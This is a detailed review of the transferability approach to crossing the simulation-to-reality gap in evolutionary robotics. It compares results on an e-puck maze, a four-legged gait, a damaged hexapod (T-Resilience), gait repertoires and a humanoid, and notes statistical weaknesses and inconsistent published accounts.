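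The variation has to occur between trials because a controller can depend on noise that is always present. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and his coauthors made the simulator noisier than the real robot throughout every trial. Some controllers evolved to use the extra noise and failed on the robot.

Jakobi varied the maze's corridor width between 13 and 23 cm, the length of the first corridor between 40 and 60 cm, and the length of the lit section between 2 and 12 cm. The robot started up to 22.5 degrees off a straight course. Near the missing junction, the simulated sensors returned values that were sometimes high, low or random, so no network could rely on the wall behind the robot. His 1997 article gives these ranges, although Koos and his coauthors describe them as unspecified.

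He also changed the wheel speeds from trial to trial, which made the robot curve when it should have gone straight, and he changed how strongly the infrared sensors responded to distance. Koos and his coauthors don't list either among the parameters they varied. This could matter a great deal, because varying the maze prepares a controller for different mazes, but a physical e-puck also differs from the simulated one in its motors and sensors. If the noise-based controllers always evolved with the same simulated motors and sensors, evolution didn't select for controllers that tolerate errors in those parts of the simulator.

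The noise-based method may also have been limited by the number of evaluations. Koos and his coauthors say it needs more of them, citing a study by Pinville and colleagues in which a simulated robot had to remember two letters before choosing an arm of a T-maze. Pinville and colleagues implemented Jakobi's method by evaluating controllers in ten versions of the task, chosen at random each generation. They counted a run as successful if its best controller solved at least 150 of 180 versions. With a limit of 3.8 million evaluations, 12 of 20 runs succeeded, and half of those needed more than 1.2 million evaluations.

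So the 3 out of 10 is best read as the result of one incomplete attempt to reproduce Jakobi's method. It still lends some support to Mouret and colleagues' criticism that the method often takes many experiments and much fine-tuning of the simulator, since even experienced researchers working on Jakobi's own task had trouble deciding what to vary and by how much. The transferability approach also requires choices, including the behavioral features and the disparity measure, but in this experiment its inventors made them.

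The method's central idea, randomly varying the simulator, has been much more successful in later work than this result would suggest. Now known as domain randomization, it is among the most widely used ways to get learned controllers across the reality gap, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. They say it contributed to robot hands that manipulate objects, four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing. Researchers have also automated some of the choices that Jakobi left to the designer. One method widens the range of variation as the controller improves, and another estimates suitable ranges from data recorded on a real robot.

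### Transferable controllers were not robust

Koos and his coauthors also ran the final controllers in 180 variants of the simulated maze task. The noise-based controllers solved 83 percent of them, while those from the transferability approach solved only 19 percent. The ranking was reversed on the real robot, where the transferability approach had succeeded in every run and the noise-based method in fewer than a third.

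These results are consistent with each other. The transferability approach used only one maze, so nothing rewarded a controller for coping with a wider corridor or a different starting angle. This does no harm if the robot will only work in that maze. But a company that wanted to send the robot into many buildings would learn little from a perfect match in one of them.

The noise-based controllers had the opposite problem. They could handle many mazes, but all 180 variants were simulated. If the model of the infrared sensors is slightly wrong and nobody varies it, every variant contains the same error, so a controller can solve most of them and still fail on the robot.

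Pinville and colleagues found that the same kind of search can produce robust controllers when robustness is an explicit goal. They used a surrogate model to estimate performance across many situations. Controllers evolved in a single version of the letter maze solved a median of 3 of the 180 versions. With the surrogate, the median rose to 170, and it was 150 on another 180 versions not used in the search. All these tests were in simulation, so they show that the controllers were robust but not that they would transfer to a real robot.

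Later experiments with e-pucks suggest that robustness in simulation gives some information about transfer, but not much. In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) collected 1,021 controllers that earlier studies had tested on groups of physical e-pucks. They compared each controller's real score with its score in the simulator used to design it and its score in a simulator that used a different model. Predictions from the design simulator were typically off by 100 percent of the real score, compared with about 50 percent for the other simulator.

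When Ligot and Birattari evolved new neural networks in the second simulator, the networks lost 86 percent of their score on the real robots, compared with 81 percent for networks evolved in the original simulator, so the second simulator wasn't simply more realistic. They conclude that the controllers had overfitted, adapting to the peculiarities of whichever simulator they evolved in. A different simulator exposes some of this overfitting because it has different peculiarities.

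The second simulator was much less useful for choosing between two controllers. Across 43,520 pairs, it identified the controller that did better in reality 54 percent of the time, against 47 percent for the design simulator. Ligot and Birattari suggest that such predictions could replace some of the robot tests in the transferability approach. With 54 percent accuracy, they might help to discard the least promising controllers but would be poor for picking the final one.

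## What did it achieve on a four-legged walking robot?

In the maze, avoiding the simulator's errors lowered the simulated score by only 3 percent, so efficiency and transferability hardly conflicted. Walking is a harder test because every step depends on how the feet meet the floor. Koos and colleagues used a four-legged robot when they first presented the method in 2010, and the 2013 journal article gives the full results. Two numbers determine this robot's whole gait, so the researchers were able to try gaits from all over the search space on the physical robot and compare the outcome with the simulator's predictions.

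### Eight motors and two numbers

The robot comes from a Bioloid construction kit and has an upper and a lower motor in each leg. If p₁ and p₂ are the two evolved numbers, both between 0 and 1, the controller sends motor i this target angle at time t:

α(i, t) = 75° · dir(i) · p₁ − 75° · p₂ · sin(2πt − φ(i))

The first term is the angle around which the motor swings. Its sign, dir(i), is +1 for the front-right and rear-left legs and −1 for the other two, so diagonally opposite legs share a posture. The second term is the swing, whose shift φ(i) is zero for the upper motors and a quarter of a cycle for the lower ones, so the lower part of each leg moves slightly after the upper part. With t in seconds, every motor swings back and forth once per second, which gives ten strides in a ten-second trial.

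With p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.2, for example, the motors of the front-right leg swing between 15° and 45°. No motor can go beyond 75° in either direction. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, the formula gives angles from 15° to 105°, so each motor stays at 75° for 39 percent of each stride. The limit cuts off part of the swing whenever p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1, which is true of half the search space.

The formula contains no sensor readings, so the robot repeats the same motions even when its feet slip. All gaits also have the same rhythm, so limiting step frequency, one of the simple rules Mouret and colleagues suggest for spotting unreliable gaits, would be useless here. The gaits differ in how far, and therefore how fast, the legs swing. At p₂ = 1, a motor that swings around its middle position covers 150° and back every second, compared with 30° and back at p₂ = 0.2.

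The simulator used Bullet, an open-source physics library. Another library would probably not have avoided the reality gap. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report that the team also tried ODE and Dart over the years, but all three libraries led to reality gaps and none was notably more accurate than the others.

### Simulated champions on a real floor

In ten runs of the simulation-only baseline, the winning controllers covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm on the robot, or about 13 cm and 4 cm per stride.

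The distances walked by the ten winners also varied much more on the robot than in simulation, with a standard deviation of 425 mm compared with 55 mm. Their simulated scores were so similar that an experimenter could hardly have used them to pick the best of the ten.

The average of 411 mm is imprecise because it comes from ten results with a standard deviation of 425 mm. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 110 to 715 mm, and even the top of that range is only a little over half of what the simulator predicted.

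### Mapping every gait

Koos and his coauthors then ran about 5,500 gaits on the physical robot and interpolated between them. The walking alone would have taken more than 15 hours. They repeated this in the simulator, which gave them two fitness landscapes, maps on which each point is a controller and the height is the distance it covers. As far as Mouret and colleagues knew, nobody had seen a real robot's fitness landscape next to its simulated one before.

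Such a map is feasible only because the gait has just two parameters. If the 5,500 gaits formed a regular grid, it would have about 74 values for each parameter. Adding a third parameter at the same resolution would require around 400,000 trials, or 47 days of uninterrupted walking. The map was therefore useful for studying the reality gap, but people using the method could not repeat this step on a more complicated robot.

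The simulated landscape has four main peaks, one higher than the rest. The real landscape is noisier, as expected of physical measurements, but its overall shape is simpler, and it seems to have only one important peak. Both have a large area of poor gaits, but their areas of good gaits overlap only in a small zone on one of the simulated peaks.

In one corner of the map, simulated fitness is high and real fitness is very low, so a search that ends there produces a typical reality gap. This could also explain why the baseline's real scores vary so widely. Some runs may climb the peak that partly exists in reality, while others climb a peak that exists only in the simulator. Their simulated scores could then be nearly the same even though their real scores differ widely.

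The overlap is small, but it contains many controllers that cover more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot. Mouret and colleagues consider such gaits comparable to hand-tuned ones. When they watched gaits from this overlap, the movements in the simulator and on the floor matched well. This supports the first hypothesis of the transferability approach for this robot, because the simulator is accurate for some behaviors and some of those do the task well.

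### Does better walking in simulation mean worse walking in reality?

The other hypothesis is that efficiency in simulation conflicts with transferability. The gap between 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm in reality is not enough to establish this, because the simulator may overestimate the distance every gait covers. If every gait covered a third of its simulated distance in reality, the gap would be about as large, but the best gait in simulation would also be the best on the robot, so there would be no conflict.

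The landscapes show that the simulator's error varies between behaviors. The simulator predicts long distances for some behaviors that hardly move the real robot. If it multiplied every distance by the same factor, both landscapes would have peaks in the same places, only at different heights.

Koos and his coauthors ran two further experiments to see what happens when the search in simulation improves. In the first, they added a diversity objective to the simulation-only baseline. The average score in simulation rose from 1,294 to 1,379 mm, while the average on the robot fell from 411 to 385 mm.

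The rise in simulated distance makes sense because the landscape has four peaks, and diversity helps a population avoid settling on the first one it finds. The best simulated gaits on the map cover about 1,500 mm, so the plain baseline usually stopped well short of them, even with only two numbers to optimize. However, the extra 85 mm did not carry over to the real robot.

The 26 mm drop on the robot means little by itself, because real scores vary by hundreds of millimeters from run to run. But the better optimizer brought no visible benefit on the real robot. The experiment also suggests that diversity, one of the transferability approach's three objectives, does not alone explain the method's success. On this robot, diversity without predicted disparity left the reality gap as wide as before.

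In the second experiment, Koos and his coauthors ran the current champion, the controller with the highest simulated fitness so far, on the robot every five generations. As evolution went on, the champions performed worse on the robot even though their simulated fitness improved.

This is the most direct evidence for the conflict. Suppose again that real distance were always a third of simulated distance. A champion that improved from 900 to 1,300 mm in simulation would improve from 300 to 433 mm on the robot. A decline means that selection was replacing gaits with ones that were better in the simulator but worse on the robot.

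Statisticians call this pattern overfitting and often limit it by stopping training early. Early stopping could help here too, but the simulated scores don't show when to stop, so someone would have to keep testing champions on the robot. Those trials would only show whether to continue, whereas the transferability approach also uses its trials to steer the search toward behaviors more likely to work on the robot.

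The evidence shows this conflict among the gaits that score highest in simulation. Other improvements in simulation can be useful, since one zone of gaits exceeds 900 mm on both maps, and a search that starts among gaits that barely move has to improve them in simulation to reach it. The conflict arises when the search leaves reliable gaits to gain another few hundred millimeters in simulation.

### Giving up simulated distance for real distance

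The transferability approach produced controllers that covered an average of 906 mm in simulation and 848 mm on the robot. In the best run, the final controller covered 1,132 mm in simulation and 1,099 mm on the robot.

| Method | In simulation (mm) | On the robot (mm) | Share of simulated distance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-only baseline, average | 1,294 | 411 | 32% |
| Baseline with diversity, average | 1,379 | 385 | 28% |
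| Transferability approach, average | 906 | 848 | 94% |
| Transferability approach, best run | 1,132 | 1,099 | 97% |

With the method, the robot walked an average of 388 mm less than the plain baseline in simulation but 437 mm farther in reality. The real distance more than doubled and is above the plausible range for the baseline's true average, so the improvement is convincing despite the small number of runs.

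The simulated score fell by 30 percent, ten times the relative loss in the maze. The walking controllers that scored highest in simulation mostly failed to reproduce those scores on the real robot, so a reliable controller had to come from those with lower simulated scores.

Still, 30 percent probably overstates how much distance must be given up for a reliable gait. The best run fell only 162 mm short of the baseline's simulated average, and its controller transferred almost perfectly. The average run could have found a faster gait without losing accuracy, but it had to divide its population among three objectives and rely on a surrogate based on few trials. The 388 mm loss therefore comes partly from requiring transferability and partly from an incomplete search. Even the best run did not reach the limit, since some gaits cover about 1,500 mm on the real robot.

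The average of 848 mm is slightly below the 900 mm that Mouret and colleagues treat as comparable to a hand-tuned gait. A typical run therefore produced a usable gait a little slower than an engineer might achieve by hand, while the best run clearly exceeded 900 mm. A single run of the method will probably land closer to the average than to the best result.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis later summarized the experiment as a fitness difference of less than 10 percent with the transferability approach and more than 100 percent without it. The second figure makes sense if the difference is measured relative to the real distance, since a robot that walks forward can't lose more than 100 percent of its simulated distance. The baseline's simulated distance of 1,294 mm exceeded its real distance of 411 mm by 883 mm, which is 215 percent of the real distance but only 68 percent of the simulated one.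 With the transferability approach, the difference was 58 mm, or about 7 percent of the real distance. Both figures in the summary are therefore correct, but the first describes how well the simulator predicted the final gaits, not how good those gaits were.

### Why repairing the winner helped less

Koos and his coauthors also tested a simpler method, improving controllers on the robot after evolution had finished in simulation. They took controllers from the simulation-only search and adjusted their two numbers in ten small steps, staying close to the original gait. The resulting controllers covered an average of 557 mm on the robot, compared with 411 mm without the adjustments and 848 mm for the transferability approach.

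Mouret and colleagues call the improvement from local search significant, but say the final gaits were much worse than those from the transferability approach. The landscapes suggest why. If the gait that won in simulation lies in the corner where the real robot hardly moves, most gaits around it are also bad. Small changes then make little difference to the distance covered, and measurement noise can hide that difference. The search would have to cross a wide area of poor gaits to reach the real peak, and ten small steps are seldom enough. Those steps can help a great deal if the winning gait is already on the slope of that peak.

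The transferability approach avoids this problem because it runs its trials on the robot while the population still contains gaits from other parts of the map. Local search starts testing on the robot only after evolution has discarded those alternatives.

### A weak advantage over using only the robot

Koos and his coauthors also compared the method with two approaches that got all their fitness data from the robot. One evolved gaits directly on it in 20 trials, with a population of four over five generations. The other used hardware trials to build a surrogate model of real fitness, with either inverse distance weighting or Kriging, an interpolation method that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

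Both approaches did better than the simulation-only baseline, and the surrogate models did not significantly improve on direct evolution on the robot. The transferability approach had a higher average than either, but the journal article reports only p-values below 0.1 for this advantage. If two methods were equally good, differences at least that large would occur in up to one comparison in ten, while researchers usually require fewer than one in twenty.

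The journal article's explanation is that the real landscape is easy to search because it has only two parameters. Mouret and colleagues likewise describe the problem as simple, with many good solutions. If good gaits filled a tenth of the real map, trying 20 gaits at random would turn up at least one good one 88 percent of the time, with no simulator and no evolution. If good gaits filled only a thousandth of the search space, as might easily happen with more parameters, the chance would be 2 percent.

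The simulator made the search harder in one respect. Its fitness landscape has four main peaks, three of them misleading, while the real robot's has a single important peak that a simple search can climb. Simulated evaluations required almost no resources, but that advantage matters less when 20 evaluations on the real robot are nearly enough.

For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence on whether disparity is easier to learn than real fitness. The fitness landscape has only two inputs and one main peak, so a model can approximate it fairly well from a handful of trials. The maze was a harder test because its search space was far larger. The walking experiment is much better evidence that the method beats evolution in simulation alone than that it beats learning on the robot.

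### Where the published accounts disagree

The team described this experiment several times, and the later descriptions don't always match the journal article. The main differences affect how strong the result looks and how someone would repeat it.

| | Journal article | Other account |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the method's advantage on the robot | p below 0.1 against robot-only methods | p of 0.006 or less (Mouret and colleagues) |
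| Simulated evaluations in one run | About 4,000 | About 8,000 (Mouret and colleagues); 200,000 (Cully and Mouret) |
| Which controller the robot tests | Random choice among those unlike earlier ones | The one most different from the rest, every 20 generations (Mouret and colleagues) |
| Distance in simulation and on the robot | 906 and 848 mm on average; 1,132 and 1,099 mm in the best run | 1,190 and 1,090 mm (Cully and Mouret) |

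The p-value matters most. Mouret and colleagues give a single value, 0.006 or less, for their statement that the transferability approach achieved the best real fitness. Readers would naturally apply it to every method in the comparison, including those that used only the robot, and so mistake a suggestive difference for a firm one. The journal article's more cautious figure is the better one to rely on, because Mouret and colleagues refer readers to that article for the detailed results. The large advantage over the simulation-only baseline holds whichever account is right.

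The short introduction also describes a different rule for choosing trials and a search with 40 controllers over 200 generations, or about 8,000 simulated evaluations, twice as many as the journal's settings imply. Yet both accounts give the same averages for the baseline, 1,294 and 411 mm. Either the team ran two versions of the transferability treatment, or the short introduction describes a newer version of the algorithm next to older results. The journal's settings are the better starting point for reproducing the published distances.

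In the background section of their article on walking in many directions, Cully and Mouret compare a baseline controller that moved 1.29 m in simulation and 0.41 m in reality with "the obtained solution" of the transferability approach, which walked 1.19 m and 1.09 m. The baseline figures are averages over ten runs, but the transferability figures are close to those of that approach's best single run. By these figures, the transferability approach walked 2.7 times as far in reality as the baseline, while comparing the averages of both gives a factor of about 2.1.

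Their simulated figure also differs slightly from the best run. They give 1.19 m, but the journal article gives 1,132 mm. Their figure makes the controller look faster in simulation and widens the gap between simulation and reality from 33 mm to 100 mm. This error makes the method look worse, so it is unlikely to be an attempt to make the results look better.

Cully and Mouret also write that these results took 200,000 evaluations in simulation. At about 4,000 evaluations per run, that would be enough for 50 complete runs. The discrepancy doesn't affect the amount of robot time used, because simulated walks need no robot. But it makes the search seem to have taken far more computation than it did, and a reader might conclude that a two-parameter gait needs hundreds of thousands of simulations before it will transfer.

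## Did it work on robots with more joints or with damage?

The four-legged robot's gait depended on so few numbers that methods without a simulator did almost as well as the transferability approach. In 2013, Koos and colleagues tried a harder problem with a six-legged robot that has 18 motorized joints. They disabled or removed parts of its legs to see whether it could find a new way to walk in about 20 minutes. They called this version T-Resilience and intended it for robots that must keep working where nobody can repair them.

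### Keeping the wrong model of the body

The robot has a simulation of its own body, which Koos and colleagues call its self-model. T-Resilience does not update this model after damage. It treats a missing leg as another simulator error, like badly modeled friction.

For example, a gait that pushes off with the missing leg might cover 15 cm instead of the 80 cm predicted in simulation, a disparity of 65 cm. A gait that holds that leg in the air might cover 55 cm instead of 60 cm, a disparity of 5 cm. The search therefore comes to favor gaits like the second without diagnosing the damage.

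This can only succeed if some good gaits don't need the broken part. Koos and colleagues expected a six-legged robot to have many such gaits, including keeping the broken leg off the ground, walking on its "knees", and moving low in a way closer to crawling. They expected the same of other machines with redundant parts, such as a robot arm that can still reach its target with one joint blocked.

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson had instead corrected the model first. Only half of the runs on their four-legged robot found the correct body shape, and in a related simulated experiment, finding it consistently took 600 to 1,500 tests. Koos and colleagues expected to save time by skipping the diagnosis, and accepted that the resulting gaits might be slightly slower.

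The robot still has to detect that something is wrong, which is easy. Measured with its own camera, its normal gait covers 75 cm in three seconds when the robot is intact and at most 26 cm after any of the damages tested.

### Six conditions and three rivals

Each leg has one motor that swings it forward and back and two that raise and lower it. Every motor follows the same kind of signal:

γ(t) = α · tanh(4 · sin(2π(t + φ)))

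Here α sets how far the motor swings and φ shifts the swing in time. The tanh function flattens the peaks of the sine wave, so the motor stays nearly still for much of each cycle, which gives the robot time to steady itself. The two lifting motors share one signal, which keeps the lowest part of the leg vertical. That leaves four numbers per leg, or 24 for the whole robot. Each can take five values, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible settings. One run simulates 100 controllers in each of 1,000 generations, which covers fewer than two in every trillion settings.

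For comparison, Koos and colleagues designed a tripod gait by hand. Three legs carry the robot while the other three swing forward, and then the two groups swap, as in many insects. The 24 numbers that define this gait are all values the search was allowed to use, so it could in principle find the gait too.

They tested the robot intact and with five kinds of damage, and ran T-Resilience five times in each condition. They compared it with three other methods:

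- Local search starts with a random gait, changes its numbers slightly, tests the result on the robot and keeps it if it goes farther.
- The policy gradient method tests 15 random variations of the current gait, estimates for each number whether raising or lowering it helps, and then adjusts all the numbers at once.
- The self-modeling method follows Bongard and his coauthors, and fits its new model of the body to tests of single legs.

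All runs started from random gaits. T-Resilience used 25 hardware trials and took about 19 minutes, while local search could run 50 trials in roughly the same time because it needs little computation. Koos and colleagues therefore compared the methods twice, once after about the same number of trials and once after about the same time. The algorithms could use only the robot's own sensors, but an external motion capture system measured the final gaits, so errors in the onboard camera's estimates could not inflate the results.

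### How well the robot walked again

The table gives the median distance covered in three seconds. The figures for the two learning methods were calculated from the differences Koos and colleagues published.

| Condition | Tripod gait (cm) | Local search, same time (cm) | T-Resilience (cm) | p-value, T-Resilience against local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78 | 31 | 76 | 0.008 |
| Left middle leg without power | 26 | 28 | 61 | 0.016 |
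| End of right front leg cut to half its length | 25 | 27 | 45 | 0.151 |
| Right hind leg lost | 0 | 28 | 30 | 0.548 |
| Right middle leg lost | 15 | 23 | 65 | 0.008 |
| Right middle and left front legs lost | 10 | 35 | 45 | 0.063 |

On the intact robot, T-Resilience only equaled the tripod gait, so it offered no advantage to an engineer who already knows how insects walk. But its search started from random gaits, without that knowledge, and none of the other learning methods walked even half as far. The intact robot is also the plainest test of the original transferability approach on a machine with many joints, because the simulator has only its ordinary errors and none caused by damage.

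On the damaged robot, the tripod gait covered at most a third of the distance it covered on the intact robot. It made the robot turn by about 90 degrees in three of the five conditions, fall over in another, and shuffle forward and backward in the last. With T-Resilience, the damaged robot covered between 39 and 86 percent of the distance that T-Resilience had reached on the intact robot. The extent of the damage poorly predicted how much distance the robot lost. It walked 11 cm less after losing a whole middle leg, but 31 cm less after losing half of the last segment of a front leg. Koos and colleagues note that a middle leg matters less for stability.

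All five T-Resilience runs beat the tripod gait in every damaged condition. The p-value for this is as high as 0.0625 because five runs cannot produce a lower one in the test used. Every T-Resilience run also beat every local search run on the intact robot and after the loss of a middle leg, which gives the lowest possible p-value for that comparison, 0.008.

In the other conditions, T-Resilience's advantage over local search depends on whether the methods are compared after the same number of trials or the same amount of time. After the same number of trials, T-Resilience was significantly better everywhere except after the loss of the hind leg, where many trials ended with the robot tipping over. After the same amount of time, it was significantly better in only three of the six conditions. Koos and colleagues count the loss of two legs as a fourth, but their table gives a p-value of 0.063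 for it. T-Resilience had the higher median in all six conditions, and with five runs per method, a real difference can easily miss the usual 0.05 threshold, so the three weaker results don't show that the methods are equally good.

Local search ended up between 23 and 35 cm in every condition, whether the robot was intact or missing two legs. It never uses the self-model, so errors in the self-model don't affect it. T-Resilience led by 45 cm on the intact robot but by only 2 cm after the loss of the hind leg. When the damage leaves many stable gaits, the self-model still describes most of the robot, and thousands of simulated walks help far more than 25 extra trials. The simulated walks help little once the damage upsets the robot's balance. For damage that severe, Koos and colleagues suggest updating the self-model before running T-Resilience.

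### How strong were the rivals?

The policy gradient method reached medians of only 10 to 27 cm in the four conditions where Koos and colleagues tried it. It needs 15 trials for each adjustment, so it could make only two to four. The researchers acknowledge that earlier experiments with such methods usually took more than 1,000 trials and started from a gait that already worked. The comparison is fair for a damaged robot that has to get moving within 20 minutes, but it doesn't show which method an engineer with a day to spare should choose.

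Koos and colleagues report that starting the other methods from the tripod gait made no significant difference, even on the intact robot. This is odd for local search, which replaces a gait only with one that measures better, so a search that starts with a 78 cm gait should not end near 31 cm. Errors in the camera's distance estimates, which misled local search in several runs, may explain this.

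The self-modeling method did worst, with no median above 19 cm in the four conditions tested. Sometimes it inferred the wrong body. On the intact robot, it failed mainly because of the reality gap. Nothing in the method keeps evolution from exploiting the errors that remain in the new model. The problem was harder than the one Bongard and his coauthors had studied, because the method had to estimate 30 unknown parameters from the readings of an accelerometer on the robot. The original experiment used exact measurements from an external camera.

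The experiment has no simulation-only baseline that uses the unchanged self-model. The self-modeling method comes closest, but it also changes the model, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from predicting disparity. Some of it may have come from choosing the best controller that had run on the robot, as T-Resilience does at the end. A person could also evolve a varied set of gaits in the self-model, try 25 of them on the robot and keep the best, without any surrogate. Koos and colleagues write that their results support the combination of T-Resilience's principles, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

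### Hundreds of gaits from one search

Cully and Mouret point out that a robot that can only walk forward isn't much use. T-Resilience also doesn't guarantee a straight path, because its fitness function rewarded only forward distance. Its gaits strayed 10 to 20 cm to the side in three seconds.

One remedy would be a controller that takes the desired direction as an input, but such a controller is harder to find, and every candidate would need testing in several directions. Cully and Mouret instead evolved a collection of simple gaits, each leading to a different spot. A path planner can then choose a sequence of gaits from the collection. Searching for each gait separately would be slow. It would also be wasteful, because a search for a straight walk finds and discards many turning gaits. Their algorithm, Transferability-based Behavioral Repertoire Evolution (TBR-Evolution), keeps these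 gaits.

It builds on novelty search with local competition, a method that Lehman and Stanley had used to evolve a variety of simulated creatures in a single run. TBR-Evolution compares each gait with its neighbors, the 15 gaits that end up closest to it in simulation, and selects on three objectives:

- Novelty is the average distance between the gait's endpoint and those of its neighbors. Higher is better.
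- The quality rank is the number of neighbors whose final heading fits their path better. Lower is better.
- The transferability rank is the number of neighbors with a lower predicted disparity. Lower is better.

If 4 of a gait's 15 neighbors have a lower predicted disparity, its transferability rank is 4. The ranking is local because some movements may be harder to simulate than others. Suppose every sharp left turn has a disparity of at least 12 cm, while many straight walks have less than 5 cm. If every gait were compared with all the others, the straight walks would replace the turns, and the robot could no longer turn left. With local ranks, a left turn is compared only with gaits that lead to about the same place, and the one with the lowest predicted disparity gets a rank of 0.

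A planner can build most routes from arcs and straight lines, but it needs the robot's heading at the end of each movement to do so.

### Testing the collection

Cully and Mouret first tested TBR-Evolution in simulation, without the transferability objective, so that they could do 40 runs. They compared it with 100 separate searches, each for one target. After a million evaluations, a random point in the area of interest was about 2 cm from the nearest endpoint in the TBR-Evolution collection and about 3 cm from the nearest one found by the separate searches. TBR-Evolution's headings were off by less than 1.7 degrees on average, while those from the separate searches were off by more than 15. When the separate searches favored a good heading instead, their heading error was half a degree smaller than TBR-Evolution's, but the distance to the nearest endpoint was more than 4 cm.

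The collection had few gaits that led to spots close beside the robot, which take very tight turns to reach. Most of these few relied on inaccuracies in the simulator to make movements that a real robot couldn't. A search that rewards reaching new places can exploit the simulator's errors to reach them, so it needs a check on transferability as much as a search for speed does.

On the physical robot, Cully and Mouret turned on the transferability objective and ran the algorithm five times, with 60 hardware trials per run. The resulting collections contained between 352 and 394 controllers, with a median of 375. To test them, they divided the area within reach into 30 regions and ran one controller from each. The median distance between the simulated and real endpoints was 13.5 cm, though in every run a few controllers missed by much more.

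Cully and Mouret consider an error of 13.5 cm acceptable given the robot's size, its loose joints and the precision of its position estimates. But the endpoints were only 20 to 60 cm from the start, measured along the path, so the error was about a quarter to two thirds of the length of the movement. That is accurate enough if the robot checks its position after each movement and plans the next one accordingly, but it would soon be far off course if it carried out a long sequence without checking.

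The 30 controllers also had the best predicted transferability in their regions, so if the predictions are at all reliable, the other 345 or so are probably less accurate on average.

### Was it faster than learning one target at a time?

For comparison, Cully and Mouret used the ordinary transferability approach to learn a single gait that takes the robot 40 cm forward and 30 cm to the right. They chose this target because it is harder than walking straight ahead but easier than a U-turn. TBR-Evolution had used 60 trials for the 30 controllers they tested, or two per controller. The table shows how the transferability approach performed with different numbers of trials for its one controller.

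| Method | Trials per controller | Median endpoint error (cm) | p-value against TBR-Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBR-Evolution | 2 | 13.5 | |
| One target at a time | 2 | 23.4 | 0.12 |
| One target at a time | 8 to 14 | 15.6 and 10.6 | 0.23 and 0.35 |
| One target at a time | 20 | 4.5 | 0.06 |

By these medians, the reference method needed four to seven times as many trials per controller to match TBR-Evolution. With 20 trials per controller, it was three times as accurate, but 60 trials would yield only three controllers. A robot that repeats one movement should learn it well, while one that has to find its way around a room needs many movements, even if they are less accurate. None of the differences reaches the usual significance level, and there were only five runs of each method.

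Cully and Mouret nevertheless conclude that TBR-Evolution was about 25 times faster. They get this number by including controllers they didn't test. A typical collection had 217 controllers with a predicted disparity below 15 cm. More than half of the 30 tested controllers had an actual disparity below 15 cm, so they estimate that 100 to 150 of the 217 are usable. Dividing the 60 trials by that estimate gives 0.4 to 0.6 trials per controller, compared with 8 to 14 for the reference method.

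This estimate is probably too high. The tested controllers were the most promising in their regions, so the share of usable ones among the rest may well be lower. The calculation also assumes that each separate search would start with no data, but trials for one target could help train the surrogate for the next, since the robot and simulator stay the same. Four to seven times is closer to what the experiment measured, though that figure compares results for one target with results for 30 spread over the whole area.

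The comparison also does not show how much the transferability objective contributed, because both methods used it. Cully and Mouret did not run a collection evolved purely in simulation on the physical robot, so it is unknown how much larger the 13.5 cm error would have been without the objective. The experiment is evidence for building many gaits at once, and it shows that the transferability approach can be part of such a search.

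### A humanoid and robots with wheels and legs

Balancing is harder on two legs than on six, since a six-legged robot can lift three legs and still stand. *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller* (Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues, 2013) applied the transferability approach to DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid robot. It used central pattern generators, controllers modeled on how animals produce rhythmic movements. These take little computation and can produce a smooth walk, but they are hard to tune because a small irregularity in the rhythm can make the robot fall. Ferreira, Silva and André describe an earlier controller of this type, also for DARwIn-OP, that combined a few basic movements driven by oscillators.

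Oliveira and colleagues kept the basic scheme but replaced the single fitness score with several simulated measures of walking. Humanoids are natural candidates for the method because if a robot stays upright in simulation but falls in reality, the disparity is large and immediately obvious.

Cully and Mouret list this humanoid study among the successful uses of the approach and say that the walking experiments on two, four and six legs each took at most 25 hardware trials. The result is encouraging because balance was the main difficulty when the six-legged robot lost its hind leg. But being listed as a success is much less informative than the hexapod's measured distances, and it doesn't show how the humanoid would have walked without the transferability objective.

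Before T-Resilience, Koos and Mouret (2011) proposed a transferability-based method in *Online discovery of locomotion modes for wheel-legged hybrid robots* that would let robots with both wheels and legs discover ways of moving while in use. Such a robot may be able to roll, walk or combine the two, and the best choice can change with the ground. This conference paper is mainly a precursor to T-Resilience, and the evidence for T-Resilience comes from the experiments with the damaged hexapod.

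### Has anyone outside the team repeated the results?

At least one of the method's three inventors is an author of every study described here. Koos, Cully and Mouret worked at the same Paris institute when they developed T-Resilience. In *Evolutionary Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Mouret (2015) thanks Koos and Cully among the doctoral students and postdocs who took part in his research. The humanoid study is the most independent of the four because its first author, Oliveira, worked at the University of Minho in Portugal. But Doncieux and Mouret were coauthors, so it shows that the method could be used on another robot with its inventors' help.

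Neither hexapod experiment seems to have been independently replicated, though a less visible replication may exist. Other researchers have used parts of the idea. According to the review *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020), one project measured the disparity between simulation and reality across many designs of a flapping robot, whose movements are notoriously hard to model. Another designed robots made of living tissue and fed the results of physical tests back into the simulation as constraints. These projects suggest that the basic idea is useful elsewhere, but they don't test the distances and p-values reported for the hexapod. Leonard's thesis *Damage recovery for robot controllers and simulators evolved using Bootstrapped Neuro-Simulation* (2019) used a different method, in which the simulators evolve along with the controllers.

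The lack of outside tests matters most for the comparisons between methods. Koos and colleagues implemented all three rivals themselves, and people are usually better at getting good results from their own algorithm than from someone else's. The maze experiment had the same weakness, since the team had to guess some details of Jakobi's method. The distances the hexapod walked after recovering are less open to this doubt, because they depend only on T-Resilience and motion-capture measurements. Koos and colleagues published their source code, so another group with a similar robot could repeat the runs and add the missing simulation-only baseline.

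## How many trials on the physical robot did it need?

One run of the transferability approach used about 6 to 60 trials on the physical robot. In the table, the time in motion is the number of trials multiplied by the length of each trial.

| Experiment | Hardware trials per run | Time in motion | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-puck in the maze | About 6 | – | About 45 minutes of computing |
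| Four-legged robot | 11 | 1 min 50 s | – |
| Damaged hexapod (T-Resilience) | 25 | 1 min 15 s | About 19 minutes, including 6.3 with the robot |
| Hexapod with a repertoire of gaits | 60 | 3 min | About 2.5 hours |
| Humanoid | At most 25 | – | – |

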